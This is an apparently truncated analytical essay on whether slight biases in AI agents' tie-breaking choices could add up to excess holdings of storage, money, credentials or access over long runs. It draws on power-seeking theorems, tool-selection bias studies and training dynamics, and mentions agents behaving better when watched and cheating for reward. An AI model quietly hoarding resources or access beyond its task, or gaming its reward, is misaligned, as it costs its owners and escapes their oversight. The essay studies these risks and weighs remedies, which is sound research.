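# How small biases in an AI agent's choices could add up to large resource holdings over long tasks

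## The claim and the premises it needs

An AI agent is a program that works on an assigned task by taking actions, such as running commands or moving files, and responding to the results. On a long task it makes many choices, some of which hardly affect the task. If the agent has a slight preference for options that leave it with more storage, money, credentials or computing power, its holdings might grow large, even though nobody would object to any single choice.

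Suppose an agent administers a company's servers. In each task it finds 400 spare storage volumes (blocks of disk space that a server can attach and use like a drive) and chooses whether to keep or delete each one. Both options serve the task about equally well, so each choice is a near-tie. An agent with no preference for resources would keep a volume 50% of the time, which is the reference rate. This agent keeps a volume 52% of the time. Its bias, written δ, is the difference between the two rates, or 0.02. Over one task it keeps 208 volumes on average, eight more than the indifferent agent.

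The numbers are invented for illustration, and the eight is calculated from them. The other 200 volumes don't count as excess, because an agent with no bias would have kept those too. A company can tell the agent to delete every spare volume, and the choice is then no longer a near-tie.

### Agents, policies and trajectories

The agents run on large language models, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to produce more text. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes how a model, which can only write text on its own, becomes a "language agent": a person gives it an objective in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, and surrounding software carries out the plan and returns the results. In practice, the model reads the task and the record so far, then writes a command. The software runs the command and adds the output to the record. These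 steps repeat until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or text.

An agent's trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of its observations and actions on one task or a chain of tasks. Its policy is the rule that links situations to actions. Tarsney calls this a "strategy" and defines it as a specification, for each point of choice, of either an action or a probability distribution over actions. Under its policy, the server agent chooses "keep" with probability 0.52 and "delete" with probability 0.48. This rule is a regularity in how the trained model responds, which nobody wrote down, and it can be found by counting the agent's choices.

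Holdings are everything the agent controls at a given moment, including storage, money, running processes, and credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems). It isn't always clear which option increases them. If a cloud provider charges monthly for a spare volume, an agent with its own budget that keeps the volume has more storage but less money. Tarsney proves more generally that neither power nor any other goal that is useful for most purposes ranks all the options an agent might face, unless one already knows something about what the agent wants. Measuring a bias towards resources therefore requires specifying beforehand which resources count and how to weigh them against each other.

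### Six premises

Large excess holdings follow only if all of these hold:

1. A long run contains many near-ties.
2. The agent breaks them with a consistent bias.
3. The bias favours resources.
4. The choices add up instead of cancelling.
5. The agent keeps what it gains.
6. Nobody removes it.

The fourth premise is mathematical, because the total can be calculated from the number of near-ties, the size and direction of the bias, and the way one choice affects the next. The other five are empirical claims about what agents do and what their surroundings are like. Premises 5 and 6 also affect the calculation, since the rate at which holdings disappear helps determine whether the total levels off or keeps growing.

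Theory does little to establish the second and third premises. In the standard model of rational choice, which Tarsney uses, an agent picks the option with the greatest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). If several options tie, the agent may choose any of them. An agent whose goals give it no reason to prefer either option can therefore rationally keep every spare volume or delete every one. Any consistent bias in its choices must come from something else, such as training, and only observation can establish that the bias exists and which direction it takes. A bias towards deleting spare volumes would satisfy the second premise but leave the agent with fewer resources than an otherwise identical agent with no bias.

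The premises can also fail partially. If each task had 4 near-ties instead of 400, the same bias would yield one extra volume in about twelve tasks, which would hardly matter. If the agent kept 52% of volumes on database servers and 48% on web servers, with equal numbers of each, the average would be back at 50%. If either of the last two premises fails, the excess can disappear even when the others hold. For example, a script that deletes unattached volumes every night would return the excess to zero, whatever the value of δ. If the script missed a quarter of them, two of the eight extra volumes would remain.

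The fifth and sixth premises are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies. The fifth concerns whether the agent later releases what it kept. The sixth concerns whether anyone or anything else removes it, such as an administrator who reviews the storage bill or a reset that wipes the environment between tasks.

No study found so far measures the whole chain in one agent. The evidence for the separate links comes from different systems in different settings, so connecting them is an inference.

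### How long agents now run

The number of near-ties depends on the length of runs, and the best-known figures on length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would take, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new systems, gives GPT-5 around 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Naam,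 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's time horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours at the stricter standard of 80% success.

In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

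Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the human completion times behind the measure. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, a published horizon of ten hours could mean anything from about four hours to 23. Equal multiples don't mean equal progress either, although Tarsney's argument doesn't need them to. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

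A more basic problem with using these numbers here is that a time horizon measures task difficulty. METR says it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, largely because they take fewer actions, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't imply 16 hours of choices.

METR's time horizon can also understate the exposure. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand separate workers could each do one. But all thousand hours count towards the accumulation of resources if the agent keeps what it holds from one problem to the next. A fairly weak agent that does easy server maintenance for months could have a short time horizon and a very long trajectory. The first premise therefore depends less on METR's curve than one might expect,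 and more on how companies deploy their agents.

The most detailed figures on this come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that, between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, probably the closest of these jobs to the server agent's, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam, who argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents do in real work, estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

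Low success rates matter for the sixth premise as much as for the first. When an agent fails, a person often has to step in, and that person might notice forty idle volumes. They might also miss them, because someone repairing a broken job is looking for the fault and has little reason to audit the disks. Meanwhile, the amount of agent activity is increasing. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Much of that may be many short runs in parallel, so the figures don't measure how long any one run lasts, but they do suggest that agents already make far more choices than people can read one at a time.

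The figure of 400 near-ties per task is still an assumption, because none of these measurements is a count of near-ties. It doesn't seem unreasonable for an agent that runs continuously.

### Two kinds of resource-seeking

Tarsney separates final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Acquiring resources is a standard example of an instrumental goal. Storage, money and information are useful for almost any purpose, so agents with very different final goals may all have reason to collect them.

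Instrumental resource-seeking means seeking resources because they help with the task. For example, the server agent keeps a spare volume because tonight's backup may overflow the main disk, and deletes it once the backup has finished. Intrinsic resource-seeking means favouring resources whether or not they help. For example, when the same agent shuts down a server on which nothing will ever run again, it keeps the spare volumes a little more often than an indifferent agent would.

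Human administrators hate to delete a disk they might want back. A model that had picked up this habit from their writing, and followed it even when a disk had no possible use, would fit the definition of "intrinsic" even if it had no craving for disk space. The researcher Alex Turner has argued for the stronger claim that AI systems may come to seek power for its own sake.

The distinction between instrumental reasons and intrinsic leanings matters most for the fifth premise. A competent agent that holds a storage volume only for a backup has no reason to keep it once the backup is done, whereas an intrinsic leaning to hold resources doesn't lapse when the task ends. The distinction is less clear over a long chain of tasks, because spare storage could always turn out to be useful for the next one, and an agent that reasons this way may never delete anything.

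### Plans and mistakes

Much of the writing on AI and power concerns an agent that seeks power because power would serve its goals. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who holds that, all else being equal, an agent whose objectives are problematic will usually have reason to seek power and hold on to it. In the storage-volume case, the bias also operates when other things are equal, but the agent needs no aim beyond its assigned task. Its choices about the 17th and 312th volumes need have no connection except that the same small bias is present in both.

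An agent with a plan would coordinate its choices. It might give up a hundred worthless volumes to avoid attention but keep one administrator's password, and it might behave better when it believed someone was watching. An agent with only a constant bias of two points would show that bias whether or not it was being watched, on whatever near-ties came up in its work.

Doubts about planned power-seeking also apply only in part to the small-bias argument. Tarsney discusses two critics: Gallow, who accepts that some goals are useful for most purposes but doesn't think power-seeking is among them, and Thorstad, who argues that the formal theorems on the subject fail to show what they claim. Tarsney defends a modest version of the power-seeking claim, and finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A server agent with a spare disk is far from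 that position. The small-bias argument could still hold if the critics are right, because it doesn't rely on those theorems. But the theorems don't support it either, so its third premise needs evidence about how agents actually choose.

Long runs also go wrong through ordinary errors. An agent misreads a configuration file at step 40 and builds on the mistake, and by step 900 the server is in a state that nobody wanted. Such errors can do great damage, but their effects on the agent's holdings roughly cancel out over many runs, because some leave stray volumes behind and others destroy volumes that the agent should have kept. A bias of 0.02, by contrast, shifts the average amount the agent holds.

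Forgetting can increase an agent's storage holdings even if the model has no preference for storage. Cloud storage generally stays until someone deletes it, so an agent that loses track of a temporary volume leaves it in place, and forgetting cannot reduce the number of volumes. Strictly, this effect belongs in the reference rate, because an indifferent agent with an equally poor memory would leave the same volumes behind. An investigator who set the reference rate at 50% and ignored forgetting would mistake its effect for bias.

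## Near-ties and what decides them

How close in value two options must be to count as a near-tie depends on the agent's training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Two options are a near-tie if their expected task values differ by too little for this process to teach the agent to prefer the better one.

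### How small the difference has to be

A common form of this training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model as it was beforehand. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, restate a known result about the ideal outcome. The trained model gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the base model times exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. For a choice between two options, it follows that:

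new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. If the base model keeps 52% of spare volumes, so does the agent.

Under the formula, a reward difference of 0.08β is enough to move an even choice to 52%, so an ordinary reward difference of that size would produce the server agent's whole bias. A difference of 0.01β moves the choice by only a quarter of a percentage point. When the bias is as small as 0.02, two options therefore count as nearly tied only if their rewards differ by much less than 0.08β. Nobody has measured these thresholds for a deployed agent.

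Actual training is messier. Developers often leave out the explicit penalty, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues note, although the model usually stays fairly close to where it started. Without the penalty, training can enlarge a small bias. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the balance between two outcomes shifts when training only maximises reward:

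d/dt log( p(keep) / p(delete) ) = p(keep)·a(keep) − p(delete)·a(delete)

Here p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the agent's average reward. If keeping and deleting earn the same reward, they have the same advantage, so the more probable one gets the bigger push.

The advantage is positive only while the agent still sometimes does something worse. Suppose an agent at first breaks the server in half its attempts and keeps the volume in 52% of the rest. By the time it breaks the server in only 0.1% of attempts, the equation gives about a 68% chance that it keeps the volume when it doesn't break the server. The starting numbers are invented, but the mechanism is a little unsettling because the agent gained those 16 percentage points from rewards for not breaking the server, and nothing rewarded keeping the volume over deleting it.

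Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, but their proof covers an idealised learner. In their simplest experiment, GRPO, a standard training method, settled on one of four equally good regions of a grid. In another toy problem, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that GRPO with the penalty kept both of two equally good regions. So training may preserve or enlarge a bias, depending on the details. Either way, the bias's direction comes from whatever the model already slightly preferred.

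### Hard cases

A volume that costs nothing today might be useful next week. Whether keeping it is a near-tie depends on the time span the reward covers. If every training task ends before the volume could be used, its later usefulness never affects the reward, and the options tie. But suppose developers train the agent on chains of tasks, and one time in a hundred the lack of a spare volume ruins a later task worth a reward of 1. Keeping the volume then raises the expected reward by 0.01. With β at 0.05, that moves an even choice to 55% in favor of keeping it; with β at 1, it hardly changes the odds. An agent that learned to keep volumes this way has an instrumental reason, so its extra volumes aren't evidence of an intrinsic bias.

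Costs can be missing from the reward in the same way. The company pays for the volume every month, but if the reward doesn't include the bill, training won't teach the agent that the company prefers to save the money.

Vague instructions create another kind of tie. An administrator who writes "Clean up the servers" may feel strongly about whether the spare volumes should go, but would need to add a sentence to tell the agent. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested a similar case in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, using two tools for sending email (a tool is a program that a model can call). One tool had an extra, optional field for copying in a second recipient. When the request didn't mention a copy, five models chose that tool in 45% to 63% of trials, and mostly took whichever tool came first in the list. When the request asked for a copy, all five chose the tool with the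 extra field every time.

The researchers also renamed the capable tool's "to" field "recipient_id". Three of the five models then chose the capable tool in only 53% to 67% of trials, although the other tool couldn't send the copy. The other choices were mistakes, so the split doesn't make these trials near-ties. Anyone counting near-ties has to establish separately that both options would do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a set of invented tools by requiring two other models to agree that each tool was sufficient and then having human reviewers check the cases.

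### Why the reference rate isn't always 50%

The server agent's reference rate of 50% assumes two options and nothing else to go on. Often there is something else.

The number of options of each kind affects the outcome. If the agent can delete a volume, keep it attached or keep it detached, two of the three options keep it, so a random choice keeps it 67% of the time. Li and colleagues set their baseline this way, as the share of the available tools that have the feature under study. This rule is sensible but fragile, because the baseline depends on how someone writes the list of options. Splitting "delete" into "delete now" and "delete tonight" would lower the rate to 50%.

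Defaults can matter even more. Suppose the command that shuts down a server keeps its volumes unless the agent adds an extra instruction. An agent that never considers the volumes will keep all of them, so the reference rate is 100%, and even an agent that prefers to keep volumes cannot exceed it.

Standard practice can push the rate the other way. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means using no more access than the job needs. Yang and colleagues built 544 scenarios, each offering three ordinary tools and three with more access than necessary, and all six can do the task. An agent choosing at random would pick a high-access tool first half the time. When Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the scenarios on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), the models chose a high-access tool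 first in only 0.2% to 12.9% of cases.

All of those models strongly avoid access when measured against a reference rate of 50%, but take slightly too much when measured against a rate of zero. For access rights, a reference rate of zero makes more sense, because an agent that had learned ordinary professional caution and didn't care about access for its own sake would almost always pick the ordinary tool. But the choice of rate is a judgment about what a normal agent does, and the sign of δ depends on it.

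Where possible, it is better to measure the reference rate directly. An investigator could give the same agent two versions of a choice, with the same wording and order, that differ only in who ends up controlling the volume. If the agent keeps 52% of volumes that stay under its own control and 50% of those that pass to another team, δ is 0.02, and any bias toward the first item in a list cancels out. The volume would have to be equally useful to the task in both versions, or the difference could also reflect instrumental reasons for keeping it.

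Li and colleagues used a statistical model that separates effects in a similar way, with one coefficient for a tool's wording and others for its position. In their model, a coefficient of 0.08 would raise the chance of choosing a tool from 50% to 52%. Their median coefficient for the layout of a tool's input fields was 3.82, which would mean choosing one of two otherwise equal tools 98% of the time.

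### BiasBusters

A small difference in value doesn't by itself produce a bias. Reinforcement learning researchers call the difference in value between the best and second-best actions the "action gap", and *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) points out that when this gap is small, a slight error in an agent's estimates can reverse its choice. If random errors decided every near-tie, the agent would have no consistent bias, and the second premise would be false.

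Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, tested for such a bias with APIs, online services that other programs can call. They assembled ten clusters of five APIs from a large marketplace. The APIs in each cluster did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying a language. For each cluster, they prepared 100 requests that any of the five could answer and ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every API came first once. Each of the seven models therefore made 500 choices per cluster.

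They measured bias as the total variation distance from an even split, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each API's share of the choices and 20%. This is the fraction of choices that would have to move to make the split even. If one API received 60% of the choices and the other four received 10% each, the distance would be 0.4. The highest possible value with five options is 0.8. With two options, the distance is the difference between either option's share and 50%, so the server agent would score 0.02.

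Blankenstein and colleagues calculated the distance separately for the APIs and for their positions in the list, then averaged the two. The average ranged from 0.249 for Qwen3 235B to 0.377 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the weakest preference among APIs, at 0.249, but the strongest among positions, at 0.504. Models tended to choose by position when no API stood out.

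Five of the seven models, each from a different developer, also mostly favoured the same APIs. A company that used several models might therefore find that their preferences didn't average out.

Wording explained some of this. The best predictor of a choice was how closely an API's description resembled the request, but a regression on seven features, including that one, explained less than 40% of the variation for every model. When the researchers replaced the description of the most popular API with random text, about 42% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices shifted. Scrambling all the names and descriptions made Gemini's choices less even, although one might expect it to even them out by leaving the model with nothing to prefer.

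Training text also affected which API a model chose. The researchers continued the pre-training of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) of text full of mentions of one API. The model had chosen that API 0.6% of the time before. This rose to 12.2% a third of the way through the new text and 12.8% by the end. That is still below the 20% an even split would give, so the exposure mostly reduced a bias against the API. But the shift of twelve points is six times the server agent's bias, and it came from the added text alone, without any reward for choosing the API.

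Larger models were less biased, though the researchers showed this only within the Qwen3 family, from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Raising the randomness of GPT-3.5's output from the lowest setting to the highest reduced its bias score only modestly, from about 0.350 to 0.285.

The models in the experiment didn't choose repeatedly between the same two options, as in a two-armed bandit experiment, and had no stored memory that could make their choice of tools drift between tasks. BiasBusters is good evidence that models break near-ties with a large, repeatable bias, but that bias concerned providers and wording, and none of the options left the model with more resources.

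### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in BiasBusters, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues tested five newer models in August and September 2026 and still found the bias. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first in 92% to 100% of trials. Qwen3.7-Plus picked the first order-placing tool every time, whatever else differed between the two, even though BiasBusters had found an earlier Qwen model the least biased of its seven. Li and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to a minimum, so agents that reason before acting may be less biased. However, BiasBusters found substantial bias even when models were allowed a short reasoning step.

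Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that praise such as "world-class" also worked. A description that combined four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points in two small OpenAI models. The results on list order are more useful here because the bias shrank when the task gave a reason to choose. With identical listings, GPT-5.4-nano chose the first tool 72 points more often than the second. With differently worded but equivalent listings, the gap was 47 points. When only one tool covered the region or language that the request needed, the gap was zero. We would expect this from the definition of a near-tie, although Wang made this comparison after seeing the data.

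Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed opposite position biases in the two studies. In Wang's exploratory trials, it chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. In Li and colleagues' order-placing task, it chose the first tool every time when the two differed only in a name or description. Neither study explains the difference. This is a problem for the accumulation argument, because a bias that is strong and repeatable in one setting can reverse in another, and could therefore largely cancel out over a long and varied run.

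Preferences about wording or order could also raise an agent's holdings indirectly. If menus tend to list "keep" before "delete", or describe keeping as "safe" and deleting as "destructive", an agent with no interest in resources might still accumulate many disks. This is conjecture, and by the definitions used here the effect belongs in the reference rate, though it would still increase the agent's holdings.

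### Choosing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a second, smaller model selects from the list the APIs that can handle the request, and ordinary software picks one of those at random. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini's combined bias fell from 0.380 to 0.094. The smaller model almost never selected an unsuitable API, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones.

The random step has to happen outside the model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 gave 42 in 78% of calls, and that when asked to flip a coin it gave heads 85% of the time. If the server agent settled each near-tie by asking that model to flip a coin, with heads meaning "keep", it would keep 340 of the 400 volumes on average, and the bias would rise from 0.02 to 0.35.

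A model that says it chose at random may not have done so. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that two models that made this claim mostly favoured a particular answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) recommends drawing a random number with an external generator and passing it to the model. A capable model can also write and run code to generate one, but *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) warns that this is expensive for an agent that has to do it often.

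For resource choices, the filter would need to be even-handed as well as accurate. When exactly two APIs were suitable, the filter in BiasBusters returned only one of them in about 46% of cases, which left nothing to randomise. Suppose a filter for the server agent also failed in 46% of cases, dropping "delete" in 25% and "keep" in 21%. With the remaining cases decided at random, the agent would keep 52% of its volumes, so the filter would reintroduce the original bias. Blankenstein and colleagues had no reason to check for this, since none of their options differed in resources.

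The remedy also works only when the agent chooses from a list of options. An API marketplace provides one, but an agent that shuts down a server may move on without considering the server's storage volumes. Someone would have to change the software so that it stops at that point and presents "keep" and "delete" as options.

Even perfectly random choice only brings the agent back to the coin's reference rate. The server agent would still keep 200 volumes that nobody needs. For access rights, random choice would do harm because it would select a high-access tool half the time, whereas the models that Parkinson and colleagues tested did so on their first choice at most 12.9% of the time. Where one option is clearly better for the owner, it makes more sense to break the tie by telling the agent so.

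Parkinson and colleagues tried this by labelling each tool with its level of access and instructing the models to use the least access they could. In their main test, every ordinary tool failed once before working. Adding both the labels and the instruction raised the share of scenarios that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a high-access tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. The equivalent for the server agent would be a monthly price on each volume and an instruction to delete whatever the task doesn't need.

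## Whether the bias favours resources

The models in the tool-choice experiments favoured certain wordings and list positions. For holdings to grow, the bias has to favour keeping things.

### Turner's argument from training

Alex Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, argues that ordinary training could make agents favour power for its own sake. His argument runs as follows:

1. People will set up AI systems to do tasks autonomously and reliably.
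2. Doing so strengthens whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably, and this behaviour carries over to new situations.
3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The AI completes those tasks by gaining it.
5. Training therefore rewards power-seeking actions again and again.
6. There is a decent chance that the parts of the network that training strengthens come to put the AI's own power first, and don't just serve the user.

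He concludes that there is a decent chance the AI will seek power for itself when it can.

Suppose the server agent often fails in training because a disk fills up, and succeeds when it has attached a spare volume beforehand. Training makes attaching volumes more likely, but it doesn't record why the volume helped. The agent might learn "keep extra storage where the logs grow quickly", or the cruder "keep extra storage". If storage is free in training and always has some possible use, both rules earn the same reward. They lead to different behaviour only later, for example on a server where nothing will ever run again.

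The first five steps describe normal training on normal work. The sixth is a guess about which rule the agent learns, and Turner claims only that it has a decent chance of being right.

The closest example comes from a simple game in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they moved it to places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that language models would make this mistake, because they have learned from text on nearly every subject and can explain what is wrong with it. When he asked GPT-4o about hoarding keys, it rejected the strategy as inefficient. But a model that can explain a mistake may still make it, particularly one like leaving a spare disk on a server, which is much less obvious than leaving a chest unopened.

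### Gwern's objection

In a comment on Turner's post, the writer gwern couldn't see how this differed from ordinary instrumental resource-seeking. Turner had predicted that agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and would seek power in unfamiliar situations without any larger plan. Gwern thought both predictions were already true of language models and would be true of any flexible agent. An agent that has to handle strange requests from billions of people benefits from keeping some savings or buying a little extra computing power, even if it can't say what for. Programmers add checks to new code for the same reason, although most of the checks never catch anything.

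Gwern also asked why it would matter if some part of the network sought power for no further reason. Every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and act. A muscle contracts without any reason of its own, but the movement still serves the person's purpose.

This is a good objection to treating every unexplained purchase of storage as a sign of a new motive, but it works less well for a habit that continues after it has stopped being useful. Suppose an agent learns to keep spare volumes because they save one task in a hundred, and then keeps them on a server that the company is about to scrap. Gwern could call this an occasional drawback of a sensible rule, Turner could call it a preference for power, and both descriptions would fit the choice. By the definition used here, the bias is intrinsic if it persists whether or not the volumes help, even if it began as prudence.

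The two accounts predict different behaviour when the agent can easily see that the resource is useless. A prudent agent should then stop keeping it, while an agent that favours resources for their own sake would still keep it.

### What the power-seeking theorems imply for ties

Turner's earlier work approached the subject by counting possible goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state s as:

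power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from that state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves the reward the agent can still influence, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

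The main theorems compare a state that offers more options with one that offers fewer. If the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, the larger set gives the agent at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set also tends to be the best choice.

For example, suppose deleting a volume leads to one outcome, while keeping it allows three, because the agent can use it for a backup, a test database or an archive of logs. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to these four outcomes. In 18 of them, an outcome that requires keeping the volume has the highest value, so 75% of the possible goals favour keeping it.

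Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the result to agents that don't maximise anything, including one that picks a final outcome at random. If the server agent picks one of the four outcomes with equal probability, it will also keep the volume 75% of the time.

This figure depends on how the agent breaks the tie. Tarsney assumes that an agent picks at random between equally good options, here "keep" and "delete", which gives 50%. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a "stubborn" agent that always takes the same action, and their theorem doesn't apply to it. If that action is "delete", the agent keeps nothing. A language model that nearly always takes the first item on a list is more like the stubborn agent than either random agent.

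Even an agent that kept 75% of its volumes this way would have no bias towards resources, because it is indifferent by assumption and 75% would be its reference rate. Measured against that rate, the server agent that keeps 52% would have a δ of −0.23. The counting argument can explain why an indifferent agent ends up with a lot of storage, but that storage doesn't count as excess holdings.

For agents that maximise reward, the 75% is a share of possible goals. Three out of four such agents would keep the volume, and each would make the same choice every time it faced the same situation. So the theorem gives no reason to expect any particular agent to keep volumes slightly more often than not.

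### What survives of the theorems

Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the claim that most goals favour power, and part of his reasoning applies well to storage. An agent that keeps a volume can still delete it tomorrow, but it can't recover a volume it has deleted. If keeping the volume preserves every possibility that deleting it offers and adds some more, then keeping it serves every goal at least as well as deleting it, and serves some goals better. If agents whose goals are served equally well by either choice split evenly between them, an agent with unknown goals will keep the volume more than half the time. It may accept a small cost or risk to do so.

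Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit this condition, because nearly every action closes off some option. He also gives an example in which extra options make no difference. One action leads to a gamble that favours outcome A over outcome B. The other leads to a choice between two gambles, both of which favour B over A. An agent that prefers A takes the first action, and an agent that prefers B takes the second. An agent with random goals is therefore equally likely to take either, even though the second offers more choice.

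His proofs also leave out agents that value every outcome equally, on the grounds that such an agent has no real goals. A near-tie only requires the options to be about equal for the assigned task, so the server agent may still prefer one outcome for the disk. If it has no such preference, the proofs don't cover its choice.

Thorstad is more critical. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent could likewise find power useful and still refuse to take it at others' expense.

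A moral objection to robbery gives an agent no reason to delete a spare disk. Thorstad's three objections to the 2021 theorems are more relevant here, because people might otherwise cite those theorems as evidence that the bias favours resources.

The theorems mainly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues go further and conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. For the server agent, the third premise consists entirely of that conjecture.

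Another objection, from Thorstad, uses an invented environment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can do nothing except, say, count sheep, and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Then either telling agents about Dreamland could make them safe, or a sensible agent would see that all those states amount to much the same thing. Thorstad has sympathy for the second answer, but it undermines counting them separately. The storage example has the same problem. If deleting the volume comes with a choice of ten labels for the log entry, there are ten outcomes where the volume is deleted and three where it is kept, so an agent that picks among outcomes at random now keeps it only 23% of the time.

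Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, whatever rearranged versions of them would favour. An agent that values deletion at 3 and the other outcomes at 2, 1 and 0 will delete the volume, even though 18 of the 24 ways to assign those values favour keeping it. The other arrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them, and the theorems don't model training. Thorstad compares this to a person who helps an old lady across the street. There are many ways to harm her, but their number doesn't make it any more likely that the person would have grown up wanting to.

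This last comparison is less convincing for near-ties. The person's upbringing strongly discouraged harming people, whereas training barely favours either of two options that earn almost the same reward. An agent could quite easily have come out of training with the opposite leaning about spare disks. That makes the direction of the leaning harder to predict, and it doesn't support the claim that the leaning favours resources.

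### What short training runs teach

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper and now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, doesn't expect training to produce ambitious power-seeking by default. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he said that developers won't run reinforcement learning over year-long trajectories, but perhaps over "a week or a month at most". He thinks the natural prediction is that an agent learns to get as high a score as it can by the end of that period, including by cheating. Taking over the world would only make sense for much longer-term goals. He thinks short-term training could still generalise into such goals, but he doesn't expect it to.

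Shah was discussing catastrophe, and keeping a few extra disks doesn't require long-term ambition. Still, his reasoning suggests that training favours the server agent holding resources early in a run, and neither favours nor discourages it at the end. In a week-long run, a volume kept on Monday may prevent a job from failing on Thursday, so training can reward keeping it, but a volume kept in the last minute can't increase the reward.

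An agent may still keep its resources when the reward is neutral about them. Unless the reward covers cleaning up, training doesn't teach the agent to delete the volumes before it stops, so its final choices depend on what the base model already preferred. They might also depend on the habit it learned earlier in the run, which is a small-scale version of Turner's concern. Other influences could make the agent more frugal, such as a note in its memory about last month's storage bill.

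If developers lengthened tasks from a week to a month, more kinds of hoarding would become useful. Shah also points out that well-behaved agents pursue convenient intermediate goals too, because most of those goals are useful whatever the agent is trying to do. So a bias towards resources wouldn't by itself show that something was wrong with the agent's values.

### SysAdmin

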